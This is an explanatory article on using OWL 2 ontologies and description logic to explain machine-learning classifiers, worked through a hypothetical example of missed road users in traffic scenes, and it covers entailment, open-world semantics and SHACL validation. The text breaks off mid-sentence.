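# OWL 2 ontologies and description logic as domain knowledge for explaining machine-learning models

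## Why explanations of machine-learning models need stated domain knowledge

In computer science, an ontology is a set of logical sentences stating what kinds of things a domain contains and how they relate. OWL 2, the second version of the Web Ontology Language, is the World Wide Web Consortium's standard for writing ontologies. It is based on description logic, a family of logics about classes and relations. A program called a reasoner can draw conclusions from an ontology and detect contradictions in it. Biomedical researchers have long used ontologies to keep their terminology consistent. A more recent use is to help explain the decisions of machine-learning models, especially where a wrong decision can injure someone.

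### Classifiers and explanations of them

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to a case. It takes the case as a list of numbers, called inputs or features, such as the columns of a loan application or the brightness values of an image's pixels. A learning algorithm fits the function to training data, which are example cases with known labels, by adjusting the function's internal numbers until the average error on the examples is small. The trained classifier can then label cases that were not in the training data.

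In a neural network, the function consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and passes it through a simple non-linear function. Neurons between the input and output layers are called hidden neurons, and the number a hidden neuron produces for a given case is its activation. Training sets the hidden neurons' weights but doesn't label what each neuron represents, which is a large part of why people call such a model a black box.

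Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, call an explanation local if it holds only for a single case and cases very similar to it, and global if it covers the whole model. "Why did the bank refuse this applicant?" calls for a local explanation, and "What does this model generally refuse people for?" calls for a global one.

One way to get either is to train a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the complex one so that people can read it. Burkart and Huber write the task as

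$$w^* = \arg\min_{w \in \mathcal{I}} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} S(w(x), b(x))$$

where $b$ is the black box, $w$ is a candidate from some readable family $\mathcal{I}$ (decision trees of depth three, for instance), and $S$ is a penalty for disagreement between the two. For a global surrogate, $\mathcal{X}$ is the training data or a representative sample; for a local one, it is a neighbourhood of the case in question. The true labels appear nowhere in the formula. The surrogate should copy the black box, as Beckh, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge*, point out, "including its errors".

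Fidelity measures how often a surrogate agrees with the model it copies. High fidelity can be misleading. If a model fails on 5 cases in 100, a surrogate that always predicts success has 95% fidelity but explains none of the failures. A milder form of this problem occurs with real data. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) compared the fidelity of global surrogates across subgroups and found gaps in accuracy of up to 13.5%. Gaps remained even when the black box had trained on equal numbers of cases from each subgroup. A tree large enough to copy a complicated model closely may also be as hard to read as the model.

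### What attribution scores leave out

A hypothetical carmaker has trained a network to find road users in camera images. Its engineers have eight traffic scenes to study, including some in which the network missed a road user. The outcome for each scene is either "missed" or "not missed", so the engineers can treat the detector as a classifier. They want a description of the misses that a safety manager could act on, such as "a child hidden behind a van".

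The tool they would probably reach for first is feature attribution, which gives every input a score for its contribution to the output. Many attribution methods use Shapley values, an idea from game theory: a feature's score is the amount it adds to the output, averaged over all the orders in which the features could come in. Say a loan model puts the risk of default at 0.1 with no information, 0.5 given the applicant's income alone, 0.3 given the debts alone, and 0.9 given both. Income adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so it scores 0.5. Debt adds 0.2 or 0.4 and scores 0.3. The scores sum to 0.8, which is the whole rise in risk. But 0.2 of that rise appears only when both facts are present together, and half of it has gone to each column. From the two scores alone nobody could tell that the combination mattered. (Extensions of the method do score pairs of features. They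 yield a number for the pair, still without a name for the relation between its members.)

With images the difficulty is worse, since the features are pixels. The usual explanation is a heatmap that colours the influential regions, but a relation such as "behind" holds between two objects, and neither the objects nor the relation is a pixel. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) similarly objects that heatmaps rule out deeper analysis of how concepts relate. A heatmap may convey little even about a single object. According to *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), heatmaps for a classifier of bird species look almost identical, because they usually highlight the head or upper body whatever the species. The viewer still has to guess whether colour, texture or the shape of a body part led to the decision.

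An engineer who knows traffic can recognize the van in a heatmap herself, but this only works for a handful of images, not thousands. Grouping the heatmaps by computer does not solve the problem. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) notes that such clusters mostly reflect where the influential regions lie in the picture, rather than what they depict. Beckh and colleagues add that for raw sensor data such as audio signals, the scores may mean nothing to a layperson. More generally, they argue that attribution can reveal a correlation between a feature and the output, but users have to supply the reason for it from their own knowledge.

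A high score also does not guarantee that the marked region is useful for the task, though many developers and users assume it does. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues noticed that the heatmap of a classifier that told cars from horses highlighted a photographer's watermark, and the watermark turned out to be associated with one of the two classes. These two findings became a popular argument that heatmaps reveal what a model has learned. *Feature salience* (2026) disputes this inference and argues that the scores depend on how salient a feature is, not how informative it is.

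The evidence is mixed on whether the scores help people make decisions. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) audited Shapley explanations across 3,735 instances of human-AI interaction and found that they did not improve analysts' performance but consistently raised their confidence, a bad combination where errors have serious consequences. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cites several experiments in which explanations made people rely on an AI system whether or not it was right, and several more in which they reduced overreliance and improved decisions. Together, these results show that looking plausible is weak evidence that an explanation is useful. They do not show that explanations containing domain knowledge would do better.

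### What an ontology adds

Stated domain knowledge first adds a defined vocabulary. Two teams may both label "pedestrians" but disagree about whether someone pushing a bicycle counts. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist et al., 2020) discusses the same problem with the word "event". The Olympics are not an event if an ontology defines an event as having exactly one venue, but they are if it allows several. The choice is a matter of convention, but once someone has written the convention down, readers of an explanation can look up what its terms cover.

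An ontology also contains general facts that no training set contains. A set of labelled images, however large, contains pixel values and labels but not the statement "every pedestrian is a road user". Hogan and colleagues separate simple statements, such as "Santiago is the capital of Chile", from quantified ones, such as "all capitals are cities". Together, these two statements imply that Santiago is a city, although nobody entered that fact.

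This kind of conclusion can be checked. Someone who doubts that Santiago is a city can ask which sentences the conclusion came from and dispute either of them, which nobody can do with a heatmap. The check has two limits that matter for safety. First, a reasoner guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the axioms (the sentences of the ontology), so valid reasoning from a false axiom can produce a false conclusion. Second, a conclusion about a traffic scene may not explain why a detector failed. A reasoner may correctly prove that the scene contains a child behind a van when the detector failed because of glare on the lens.

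Taxonomies and knowledge graphs are often called ontologies, though both are less expressive. A taxonomy is a hierarchy of kinds in which, for example, child falls under pedestrian and pedestrian under road user. Confalonieri and Guizzardi (2023), in *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI*, place a taxonomy at the core of every ontology. On its own, however, a taxonomy cannot relate a child to a van or rule out that something is both. A knowledge graph is a network whose nodes stand for things and whose edges stand for relations between them, so it can record that this child is behind that van. Each edge holds one particular fact, so a statement about all children needs something more expressive, such as an ontology or a set of rules.

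Papers define "knowledge graph" in different ways. Hogan and colleagues call the definition "contentious" and adopt a broad one, under which a knowledge graph may include an ontology. *OntoURL* (2025), a benchmark that tests language models on ontologies, distinguishes the two more sharply and describes knowledge graphs as usually lacking formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what their statements mean. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022), a survey of knowledge in automated driving, quotes a definition that requires a knowledge graph to have both an ontology and a reasoner. When a paper reports using a "knowledge graph" for explanation, it is worth checking whether general axioms contributed to the result.

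### From semantic networks to OWL 2

Description logic arose because earlier ways of representing knowledge lacked formal semantics. In the 1960s Ross Quillian proposed semantic networks, diagrams of concepts joined by links, and in 1974 Marvin Minsky proposed frames, structured records describing typical objects. Both were easy to draw, but their meaning was hard to define precisely. William Woods objected in 1975 that the networks had no well-defined semantics. A link from "van" to "white" might mean that all vans are white, that typical vans are, or that one particular van is, and which meaning applied depended on the code of the program using the network.

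Description logics kept the classes and links and gave each construct an exact meaning. Hogan and colleagues trace them to KL-ONE, a system that Ronald Brachman and James Schmolze described in 1985, and to the language ALC, which Manfred Schmidt-Schauß and Gert Smolka published in 1991. Their designers accepted that most description logics can express less than first-order logic, the standard logic of mathematics. In return, most have a procedure that always finishes with a correct yes or no on whether a statement follows from others. First-order logic has no such procedure.

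Description logics reached a wider audience through the web. In 2004 the World Wide Web Consortium issued OWL, a language based on description logic, as a standard way to attach machine-readable meaning to data on web pages. Users soon found that it lacked features they needed for complex domains. OWL 2 followed in 2009, and a second edition in 2012 made only minor changes. The logic behind its main version, OWL 2 DL, is called SROIQ. *An Introduction to Symbolic Artificial Intelligence Applied to Multimedia* (2019) notes that most of today's mainstream description logics are sublanguages of SROIQ.

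### Four places to attach an ontology

A trained model computes with numbers and an ontology consists of sentences about classes, so somebody has to connect the two. There are four places to do this.

The inputs are the most obvious place to apply domain knowledge. An analyst can map the columns of a table of loan data to classes in an ontology, and an explanation can then use those classes. Confalonieri and Guizzardi describe an algorithm that extracts a decision tree as a surrogate and favours features belonging to more general classes, which changed the features in the tree and made it easier for people to understand. Pixels have no such mapping, so for the detector, a person or another program would have to describe each scene in the ontology's terms. A search could then look for a description that fits the missed scenes and excludes the others. Because the detector never receives these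 descriptions, even one that fits the misses perfectly may name something that had no influence on them.

Domain knowledge can also be linked to the model's outputs. In one approach that Confalonieri and Guizzardi report, people mapped the labels in the training data to ontology classes by hand, and the system used these mappings to justify its classifications. If the output is "ambulance", the system can use the ontology to add that an ambulance is an emergency vehicle, and what else is true of emergency vehicles. Users learn what the label implies, but very little about how the network arrived at it.

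To study hidden neurons, which lie closer to the computation, researchers train small additional networks, one for each class. Each takes activations from the large network and estimates the probability that its class applies to the current case. Confalonieri and Guizzardi warn that this can be inefficient because there are so many activations and not every class is recoverable from every layer. If a small network can detect from the activations that a picture contains a van, the large network has that information, but its output may not depend on it.

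The fourth place is an explanation that another method has already produced. *Semantic Reasoning from Model-Agnostic Explanations* (2021) presents ReEx, a method that adds background knowledge to the output of existing explainers that cannot use any themselves. Confalonieri and Guizzardi give a toy medical example. A model puts a patient's risk of a heart attack at 89%, and an attribution method picks out two features, asymptomatic chest pain and an upsloping segment in the heart trace. The doctor sees these features. For the patient, the system uses an ontology that defines high blood pressure as the combination of the two, and reports high blood pressure and a high risk. The example also shows a danger of this approach. Doctors diagnose high blood pressure by measuring it, so the definition is false, and the explanation would mislead the patient about both the model and their own body.

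Confalonieri and Guizzardi themselves sort the field by what the ontology is for. They distinguish three roles, which cut across the four places:

- In reference modelling, the ontology gives the designers of explainable systems a common model of their own subject. Its classes are things like user, question and counterfactual explanation, and it needs no attachment to any particular classifier, so this role lies outside the four places altogether.
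- Common-sense reasoning means enriching an explanation with background knowledge that people would take for granted. The work on inputs, outputs and hidden neurons falls here.
- Knowledge refinement and complexity management means making an explanation more detailed or more general to suit its reader. The heart-attack case belongs to it. So, arguably, does the surrogate tree with general classes, although Confalonieri and Guizzardi file that under common-sense reasoning.

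The places determine which part of the model, if any, the ontology is connected to, so they are the better guide to what an explanation can prove. The roles are more useful for deciding whether an ontology is worth the effort, and for whom.

In the journal version of *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explanations for Neuro-symbolic AI*, published online in 2024, Confalonieri and Guizzardi name a main challenge in using ontologies for common-sense reasoning: aligning the data in the statistical model with the knowledge in the ontology. Building a new ontology for every dataset gives the best fit but may take too long. Mapping features to a large existing ontology is quicker, but people still have to supervise the process and correct the mappings by hand, and in the 2023 version they acknowledge that there is "no definitive blueprint" for doing it. They also warn that an ontology is not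 automatically easy to understand and may need its own explanation.

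## Individuals, classes, property assertions and subclass axioms

Before an ontology can help describe the detector's misses, the engineers have to turn their eight traffic scenes into logical sentences, using names for individuals, classes and properties. An individual is a single thing, such as one scene or one van. A class, such as Child, is a set of individuals, and a property, such as contains, is a relation between two individuals. Other properties link an individual to a data value, such as a height in metres, but the example doesn't need any. Books on description logic call classes "concepts" and properties "roles".

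### The eight scenes as sentences

The scenes are s1 to s8, and each contains one road user, r1 to r8, that the detector should have found. In seven scenes, the annotator noted an object that at least partly hides the road user from the camera. These objects are o1 to o8, with no o6.

| Scene | Road user | Hidden behind | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | r1, a Child | o1, a Van | missed |
| s2 | r2, a Pedestrian | o2, a Van | missed |
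| s3 | r3, a Cyclist | o3, a Truck | missed |
| s4 | r4, a Child | o4, a Truck | missed |
| s5 | r5, a Pedestrian | o5, a Van | found |
| s6 | r6, a Cyclist | nothing stated | found |
| s7 | r7, a Child | o7, a Hedge | found |
| s8 | r8, a Car | o8, a Van | found |

The first row becomes four sentences:

$$\text{contains}(s1, r1) \qquad \text{Child}(r1) \qquad \text{occludedBy}(r1, o1) \qquad \text{Van}(o1)$$

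The second and fourth are class assertions, which place an individual in a class. The other two are property assertions, which relate one individual to another. Every other row also yields four assertions, except the sixth, which yields only contains(s6, r6) and Cyclist(r6). That makes 30 assertions in all. The engineers leave the last column out of the ontology because it is what they want to explain. If Missed were a class, the misses could be described as "the missed scenes", which would pick out exactly the right scenes without explaining why they were missed.

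The 30 assertions form the ontology's ABox, the part that holds facts about particular individuals. The general axioms go into the TBox ("T" for terminological), and the example has seven:

$$\text{Child} \sqsubseteq \text{Pedestrian}$$
$$\text{Pedestrian} \sqsubseteq \text{VulnerableRoadUser} \qquad \text{Cyclist} \sqsubseteq \text{VulnerableRoadUser}$$
$$\text{Van} \sqsubseteq \text{MotorVehicle} \qquad \text{Truck} \sqsubseteq \text{MotorVehicle} \qquad \text{Car} \sqsubseteq \text{MotorVehicle}$$
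$$\text{VulnerableRoadUser and MotorVehicle are disjoint}$$

The symbol ⊑ means "is a subclass of", so the first axiom means that every child is a pedestrian. Disjoint classes have no members in common. The split into two boxes is mostly a convenience, since both kinds of sentence have to be true in the same sense. It lets the engineers keep the TBox and swap in a new ABox for other scenes. SROIQ, the logic behind OWL 2 DL, has a third box for axioms about properties, called the RBox.

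Hedge appears in none of the seven axioms, an omission that turns out to have consequences.

### Interpretations

A reasoner has no idea what a child is. The names are just strings, and whether a sentence is true depends on what they stand for. *An Introduction to Symbolic Artificial Intelligence Applied to Multimedia* illustrates this with the assertion Director(kubrick). It is true if the names stand for film directors and Stanley Kubrick, but false if "Director" stands for the even numbers and "kubrick" for the number 37. Description logic deals with this by considering every possible way of giving the names a meaning. Each way is an interpretation $\mathcal{I}$, which consists of

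- a non-empty set $\Delta^{\mathcal{I}}$ of things, called the domain;
- for each individual name $a$, one thing $a^{\mathcal{I}}$ in the domain;
- for each class $C$, a set $C^{\mathcal{I}}$ of things in the domain;
- for each property $p$, a set $p^{\mathcal{I}}$ of ordered pairs of things in the domain.

A small interpretation for the first scene has a domain of three things, 1, 2 and 3. The name s1 stands for 1, r1 for 2 and o1 for 3. The classes Child, Pedestrian and VulnerableRoadUser are all the set {2}, Van and MotorVehicle are {3}, and the remaining classes are empty. The property contains is {(1, 2)} and occludedBy is {(2, 3)}. All four assertions about the scene and all seven general axioms are true in this interpretation. For instance, occludedBy(r1, o1) is true because (2, 3) is in occludedBy. If we remove 2 from Pedestrian and change nothing else, the four assertions remain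 true but Child ⊑ Pedestrian becomes false, because 2 is a child and not a pedestrian.

The domain may be infinite and may contain things that have no name in the ontology. Several results below are surprising if the reader forgets that these unnamed things may exist.

### When each kind of sentence is true

The table gives the truth conditions of the main sentence types. Most of them follow *An Introduction to Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* and the tables for SROIQ in *Bound Your Models! How to Make OWL an ASP Modeling Language* (Gaggl, Rudolph and Schweizer, 2015). The symbols ⊓ ("and"), ⊥ (the empty class), ⊤ (the class of everything), ∃ and ∀ are used to build complex descriptions, and the right-hand column is enough to understand them here.

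| Sentence | Notation | True in $\mathcal{I}$ when |
|---|---|---|
| Class assertion | $C(a)$ | $a^{\mathcal{I}} \in C^{\mathcal{I}}$ |
| Property assertion | $p(a, b)$ | $(a^{\mathcal{I}}, b^{\mathcal{I}}) \in p^{\mathcal{I}}$ |
| Negative property assertion | $\neg p(a, b)$ | $(a^{\mathcal{I}}, b^{\mathcal{I}}) \notin p^{\mathcal{I}}$ |
| Same individual | $a \approx b$ | $a^{\mathcal{I}} = b^{\mathcal{I}}$ |
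| Different individuals | $a \not\approx b$ | $a^{\mathcal{I}} \neq b^{\mathcal{I}}$ |
| Subclass | $C \sqsubseteq D$ | $C^{\mathcal{I}} \subseteq D^{\mathcal{I}}$ |
| Equivalence | $C \equiv D$ | $C^{\mathcal{I}} = D^{\mathcal{I}}$ |
| Disjointness | $C \sqcap D \sqsubseteq \bot$ | $C^{\mathcal{I}} \cap D^{\mathcal{I}} = \emptyset$ |
| Domain of $p$ is $C$ | $\exists p.\top \sqsubseteq C$ | $x \in C^{\mathcal{I}}$ for every pair $(x, y)$ in $p^{\mathcal{I}}$ |
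| Range of $p$ is $C$ | $\top \sqsubseteq \forall p.C$ | $y \in C^{\mathcal{I}}$ for every pair $(x, y)$ in $p^{\mathcal{I}}$ |
| Property chain | $p \circ q \sqsubseteq t$ | $(x, y) \in p^{\mathcal{I}}$ and $(y, z) \in q^{\mathcal{I}}$ always give $(x, z) \in t^{\mathcal{I}}$ |

An equivalence is the same as two subclass axioms, one in each direction. If one team's data uses the class Truck and a British team's data uses Lorry, the axiom Lorry ≡ Truck makes it possible to use the two datasets together.

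Domain and range axioms are really subclass axioms too. A domain axiom for occludedBy collects everything that comes first in some occludedBy pair and places that whole set inside a class. (This use of "domain" has nothing to do with the domain of an interpretation. The clash is unfortunate but standard.)

A property chain creates a shortcut. With the chain

$$\text{contains} \circ \text{occludedBy} \sqsubseteq \text{contains}$$

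a scene that contains a road user also contains whatever hides the road user, so contains(s1, o1) follows from the first row of the table. OWL 2 DL restricts how chains may feed into one another, because without such limits reasoning might never finish. A chain can also be perfectly legal and wrong. *An Introduction to Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* uses the example that whoever owns a part of something owns the whole, which would come as news to anyone who owns one flat in a large building.

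### What follows from the axioms

A model of an ontology is an interpretation in which every sentence of the ontology is true. This sense of "model" is unrelated to machine-learning models. An ontology entails a sentence if the sentence is true in every model of the ontology.

With this definition we can derive that r1 is a vulnerable road user, which nobody entered. Take any model $\mathcal{I}$ of the ontology. Since Child(r1) is true in it, $r1^{\mathcal{I}}$ belongs to $\text{Child}^{\mathcal{I}}$. The first two subclass axioms are also true, so

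$$r1^{\mathcal{I}} \in \text{Child}^{\mathcal{I}} \subseteq \text{Pedestrian}^{\mathcal{I}} \subseteq \text{VulnerableRoadUser}^{\mathcal{I}}$$

The argument used only the fact that $\mathcal{I}$ is a model, so the conclusion holds in all models. Similar arguments show that r2 to r7 are vulnerable road users and that the vans, the trucks and r8 are motor vehicles. The disjointness axiom then implies that r1 is not a motor vehicle.

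A sentence does not follow from an ontology if it is false in at least one model of that ontology. *An Introduction to Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a small ontology about films, with an axiom that every director is a person. The ontology doesn't entail that every actor is a person, because it has a model containing an unnamed actor who is not in the class Person.

The traffic ontology has the same kind of gap. The engineers know that a hedge is not a motor vehicle, but the ontology doesn't entail it, so in some models o7 is both. An axiom making Hedge and MotorVehicle disjoint would fix this. The ontology doesn't make Pedestrian and Cyclist disjoint either, but the engineers may want to leave that open for people pushing bicycles.

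An ontology with no models is inconsistent. It entails every sentence, because there is no model in which a sentence could be false. A single contradiction in scene s8 would therefore make the ontology entail that r1 is a van. Engineers have to repair an inconsistency before they can rely on any entailment, even one about a different scene.

### Missing facts are unknown

The ontology contains no statement that anything hides r6, but it does not follow that r6 is in plain view. OWL works under the open-world assumption, so a statement is not false merely because it is neither stated nor derivable. A database query, in contrast, treats a missing record as a negative answer, under which r6 would be in plain view.

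The ontology entails neither that something hides r6 nor that nothing does, because all 37 sentences are true both in models of the ontology where no occludedBy pair begins with r6 and in models where r6 stands behind a truck. Patel-Schneider (2014) states the principle in *Using Description Logics for RDF Constraint Checking and Closed-World Recognition*: "absence of information is not information about absence".

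For a safety analysis, this is often the right default. The annotator may have overlooked a lamp post, or may only have been asked to note large objects. If the engineers counted r6 as fully visible and concluded that the detector works well on visible cyclists, they would be relying on a gap in their records.

Suppose the engineers check the image and find that r6 is in plain view. OWL 2 lets them state in a single sentence that nothing hides r6, using a class expression that limits the number of occluders to zero. Negative property assertions such as ¬occludedBy(r6, o1) would not be enough, because each rules out only one named occluder. Even with an assertion for each of the ontology's 23 individual names, r6 could still be behind a truck that has no name.

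### Two names may stand for one thing

The ontology names four vans, o1, o2, o5 and o8, but these names may refer to fewer than four vans, because an interpretation can assign the same thing to more than one name. This is sometimes what the engineers want. Scenes s2 and s5 might come from the same street, with the same van parked in both, and two annotators would have no way of knowing that they had named it twice. In description logic terms, OWL does not make the unique name assumption.

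The smallest model of the whole ontology contains two things. One can be all eight scenes, the hedge, and road users r1 to r7, and the other can be r8 and all the vans and trucks. With suitable pairs for the two properties, all 37 sentences are true. This model is absurd, but no axiom excludes it. A model with only one thing is impossible because r1 is a vulnerable road user, o1 is a motor vehicle, and the two classes are disjoint, so r1 and o1 must be different individuals.

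If the engineers need to count vans, they have to state that the names refer to different vans. A single OWL 2 axiom can do this for a whole list of names.

An example from Patel-Schneider shows the combined effect of open-world reasoning and allowing two names to refer to the same individual. The data give John a name, a telephone number and two friends, Bill and Willy. A class expression describes the individuals with exactly one name, exactly one number and exactly two friends. A reasoner can't conclude that John fits this description, because he might have a second name, another number or a third friend, and Bill and Willy might be the same person. It can conclude this once four axioms are added: John has at most one name, he has at most one number, he has no friends besides Bill and Willy, and Bill is not Willy. Patel-Schneider calls adding such axioms by hand tedious and error-prone,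 and rejects it as a general solution.

Gaggl and her co-authors report that the practitioners they worked with often assumed a fixed domain and used OWL as a constraint language for it. They propose a semantics in which the domain contains exactly the named individuals and each name stands for itself. The traffic ontology would then be about exactly 23 things, and the engineers' 23 negative assertions would suffice to prove r6 visible. Without those assertions, r6's visibility would remain undetermined, because r6 could be behind any of the named objects in some model. The restriction also greatly reduces the worst-case complexity of reasoning. Deciding whether a SROIQ ontology has a model is N2EXPTIME-complete, so the time may grow doubly exponentially even on a nondeterministic machine. With the fixed domain, the problem is only NP-complete.

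### Domain axioms produce conclusions, not errors

Programmers tend to read domain and range axioms as type declarations, which they resemble. In many programming languages, such a declaration states what type of input a function accepts, and an input of the wrong type produces an error.

Suppose the engineers add a class Scene and an axiom that the domain of contains is Scene. Someone then enters contains(o1, r1) by mistake, with the van in place of the scene. The reasoner infers that o1 is a scene as well as a van, because the axiom implies that everything that contains something is a scene. It doesn't report the error a programmer would expect, because no axiom makes the two classes disjoint and so there is no contradiction. The mistake may go unnoticed until it appears in an explanation.

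In a second mistake, an engineer thinking of pedestrians declares VulnerableRoadUser to be the domain of occludedBy. But r8, the car, is occluded by a van. The reasoner therefore concludes that r8 is a vulnerable road user and, from Car ⊑ MotorVehicle, that it is also a motor vehicle. The disjointness axiom makes this a contradiction, so the ontology has no model. This time the engineers find out that something is wrong, although the error is in the new axiom rather than the data about r8.

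Patel-Schneider gives a similar example without a contradiction. Susan's record describes her only as a person, but she has enrolled at three institutions, and the domain of "enrolled" is the class of university students. A reasoner infers that Susan is a university student. A check that every enrolled individual is already recorded as a student would instead report an omission in her data. The same axiom can support either use, but the software needs to use it the way its author intended.

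### Checking data with SHACL

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has a separate standard for the second use, the Shapes Constraint Language (SHACL), which became a W3C Recommendation in 2017. A SHACL validator takes a data graph, which contains the facts, and a shapes graph, which contains the conditions the facts should meet. It returns a report that lists each violation, the individual concerned and the condition that failed. In one example from the standard, a shape requires that whatever a person works for be a company. The employer of a man called Calvin has no recorded type, so the validator reports a violation. An OWL reasoner given the corresponding range axiom would have inferred that the employer is a company.

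The difference appears throughout the traffic example. In the last row below, an annotator has entered o9 as a second name for something that hides r1.

| Rule and data | OWL reasoner | SHACL validator |
|---|---|---|
| Only scenes contain things; o1, recorded as a van, contains r1 | infers that o1 is a scene | reports o1 |
| Something hides every vulnerable road user; none is recorded for r6 | infers that something hides r6 | reports r6 |
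| At most one thing hides each road user; o1 and o9 both hide r1 | infers that o1 and o9 are the same thing | reports r1 |

The third row would be different if the property had data values instead of individuals, because two names can refer to the same van, but 3 and 4 can't be the same number. If a road user may have only one recorded height and the data contain two different ones, the OWL ontology is inconsistent, and the SHACL validator also reports a violation.

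In *SHACL*, Bogaerts, Jakubowski and Van den Bussche (2021) explain that an OWL reasoner treats the data as a set of sentences, which may have many models, and looks for what is true in all of them, whereas a SHACL validator treats the data as one interpretation and checks whether the conditions are true in it. In that interpretation, each name stands for itself and a property contains only the recorded pairs. Bogaerts and colleagues therefore argue that SHACL is itself a description logic, used for a different task. They also point out that SHACL makes a closed-world assumption only for relations, although it is commonly said to make one without qualification. Its domain contains every possible node name, including names that never occur in the data. The fixed-domain semantics of Gaggl and colleagues instead has a closed domain and open relations.

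Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026), in *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, tested the axioms of an existing OWL ontology as checks on answers from language models. Seven models answered questions by querying UniProt, a public database of proteins, and software compared their queries and results with UniProt's published ontology. Checks that used only class membership and subclass axioms flagged 0.6% of the correct answers and 3.1% of the wrong ones. With domain and range axioms added, the figures rose to 8.8% and 8.0%, so the checks flagged correct answers slightly more often than wrong ones. Orzechowski and colleagues distinguish contradictions, which are errors under both open-world and closed-world readings, from mismatches, where OWL would infer the missing type. Two annotators also examined 32 false alarms raised by the full set of checks, which additionally required every term in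 a query to be declared in the ontology. They agreed on the cause of 28. In 17, a term was missing from the ontology, and in 11, the closed-world reading caused the false alarm. These rates come from one database and won't carry over directly to traffic scenes, but they are a good reason to test an ontology as a checker before relying on it.

The engineers would probably want to use SHACL to check that annotators filled in every field, and OWL to derive what the fields imply. But the two can interfere with each other. SHACL requires validators to take subclass statements into account but leaves support for other inference optional, as does W3C's *SHACL Core* (2026), a working draft of the next version. *SHACL validation in the presence of ontologies* (Oudshoorn, Ortiz and Šimkus, 2025) gives an example where inference helps. The data record that Linda has a pet bird, and a shape requires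 her to have a pet. She fails validation unless the validator also uses the axiom that having a pet bird means having a pet.

Their next example shows how inference can do harm. John is a pet owner whose only recorded pet is a hamster, and a shape requires all his pets to be hamsters, so he passes. Adding the axiom that every pet owner has a pet should not change this, because John already has one. But one standard way of completing the data gives him a new, unnamed pet anyway. Nothing states that the new pet is a hamster, so John fails. Oudshoorn, Ortiz and Šimkus avoid this by adding as few new things as possible, but they prove that the computation can still take exponential time in the worst case, even for very simple ontologies.

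One practical solution is to restrict the ontology. In *Rewrite Once, Validate Anywhere*, Oudshoorn, Gorczyca and Arndt (2026) exclude axioms that require unnamed individuals to exist, such as the one about pet owners. Their program then builds the remaining axioms into the shapes. For instance, if every student is a person, a condition on persons also becomes a condition on students. Any standard validator can use the rewritten shapes without a reasoner, and on their benchmark this was generally faster than reasoning first and validating afterwards. The six subclass axioms of the traffic example meet the restriction. A shape requiring every vulnerable road user to have an occlusion record would therefore cover r6, who is labelled only as a cyclist in the data. The validator would report that r6 has no such record, and the annotator would have to check the image again.

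## Building complex class expressions

The general axioms of the traffic ontology relate named classes, such as Child and Van. No name in the ontology describes the scenes the detector missed, so the engineers have to build a description from existing names. OWL 2 calls such a description a class expression. Like a class name, it stands for a set of things in every interpretation and can appear in an assertion, in an axiom or inside a larger expression.

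### The operators

Logicians write class expressions with symbols, but many ontology editors use Manchester syntax, which replaces the symbols with English words. In the table, C and D are classes or class expressions, p is a property, a and b are individuals, and n is a whole number. In the last row, p has data values.

| Logic | Manchester syntax | Members in $\mathcal{I}$ |
|---|---|---|
| $C \sqcap D$ | `C and D` | $C^{\mathcal{I}} \cap D^{\mathcal{I}}$ |
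| $C \sqcup D$ | `C or D` | $C^{\mathcal{I}} \cup D^{\mathcal{I}}$ |
| $\neg C$ | `not C` | $\Delta^{\mathcal{I}} \setminus C^{\mathcal{I}}$ |
| $\exists p.C$ | `p some C` | every $x$ with at least one pair $(x, y)$ in $p^{\mathcal{I}}$ where $y \in C^{\mathcal{I}}$ |
| $\forall p.C$ | `p only C` | every $x$ such that $y \in C^{\mathcal{I}}$ for all pairs $(x, y)$ in $p^{\mathcal{I}}$ |
| $\geq n\, p.C$ | `p min n C` | every $x$ with at least $n$ different such $y$ in $C^{\mathcal{I}}$ |
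| $\leq n\, p.C$ | `p max n C` | every $x$ with at most $n$ |
| $= n\, p.C$ | `p exactly n C` | every $x$ with exactly $n$ |
| $\exists p.\{a\}$ | `p value a` | every $x$ with $(x, a^{\mathcal{I}})$ in $p^{\mathcal{I}}$ |
| $\{a, b\}$ | `{a, b}` | $a^{\mathcal{I}}$ and $b^{\mathcal{I}}$, nothing else |
| $\exists p.\text{decimal}[<1.2]$ | `p some decimal[< 1.2]` | every $x$ for which $p$ has a value below 1.2 |

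*Answering Temporal Conjunctive Queries over Description Logic Ontologies for Situation Recognition* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2024) uses most of these operators to describe traffic. It defines a driver as a human who drives some vehicle, a parking spot as a parking lane or a walkway, a two-lane road as a road with exactly two lanes, and a standing object as a movable object whose speed has the value 0.0.

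The English words "and" and "or" don't always match the `and` and `or` of a class expression. A manager who asks for road users "hidden by vans and trucks" means `occludedBy some (Van or Truck)`. The expression `occludedBy some (Van and Truck)` describes things hidden by something that is both a van and a truck, and none of the eight road users is known from the ontology to be hidden by such a thing.

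Counts are hard to use because OWL assumes neither unique names nor complete data. A reasoner can recognize a two-lane road only if the data list both lanes and state that they differ and that there are no others. A maximum of zero is easier to use. Once the engineers have checked the image, the assertion they need is $(\leq 0\, \text{occludedBy}.\top)(r6)$, which means that nothing hides r6.

OWL 2 DL's limits on property chains also rule out counting along a chain. Hogan and colleagues give the example of an airport whose flights have destinations in exactly one country. The ban covers any property that a chain implies, so if the engineers adopt the chain contains ∘ occludedBy ⊑ contains, they can no longer write `contains max 1 Child`.

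A reasoner can miss errors in a data range because it has no information about what the numbers measure. Hogan and colleagues illustrate data ranges by restricting the latitude of places in Chile to values between −66.0 and −110.0. Those are longitudes (no latitude goes below −90), but the axiom contains no contradiction for a reasoner to detect.

### Describing a hidden road user

The engineers suspect that the detector misses vulnerable road users behind motor vehicles. They add a class Scene and eight assertions, Scene(s1) to Scene(s8). A domain axiom for contains would have saved them the typing, but then one mistyped assertion could turn a van into a scene. Their expression is

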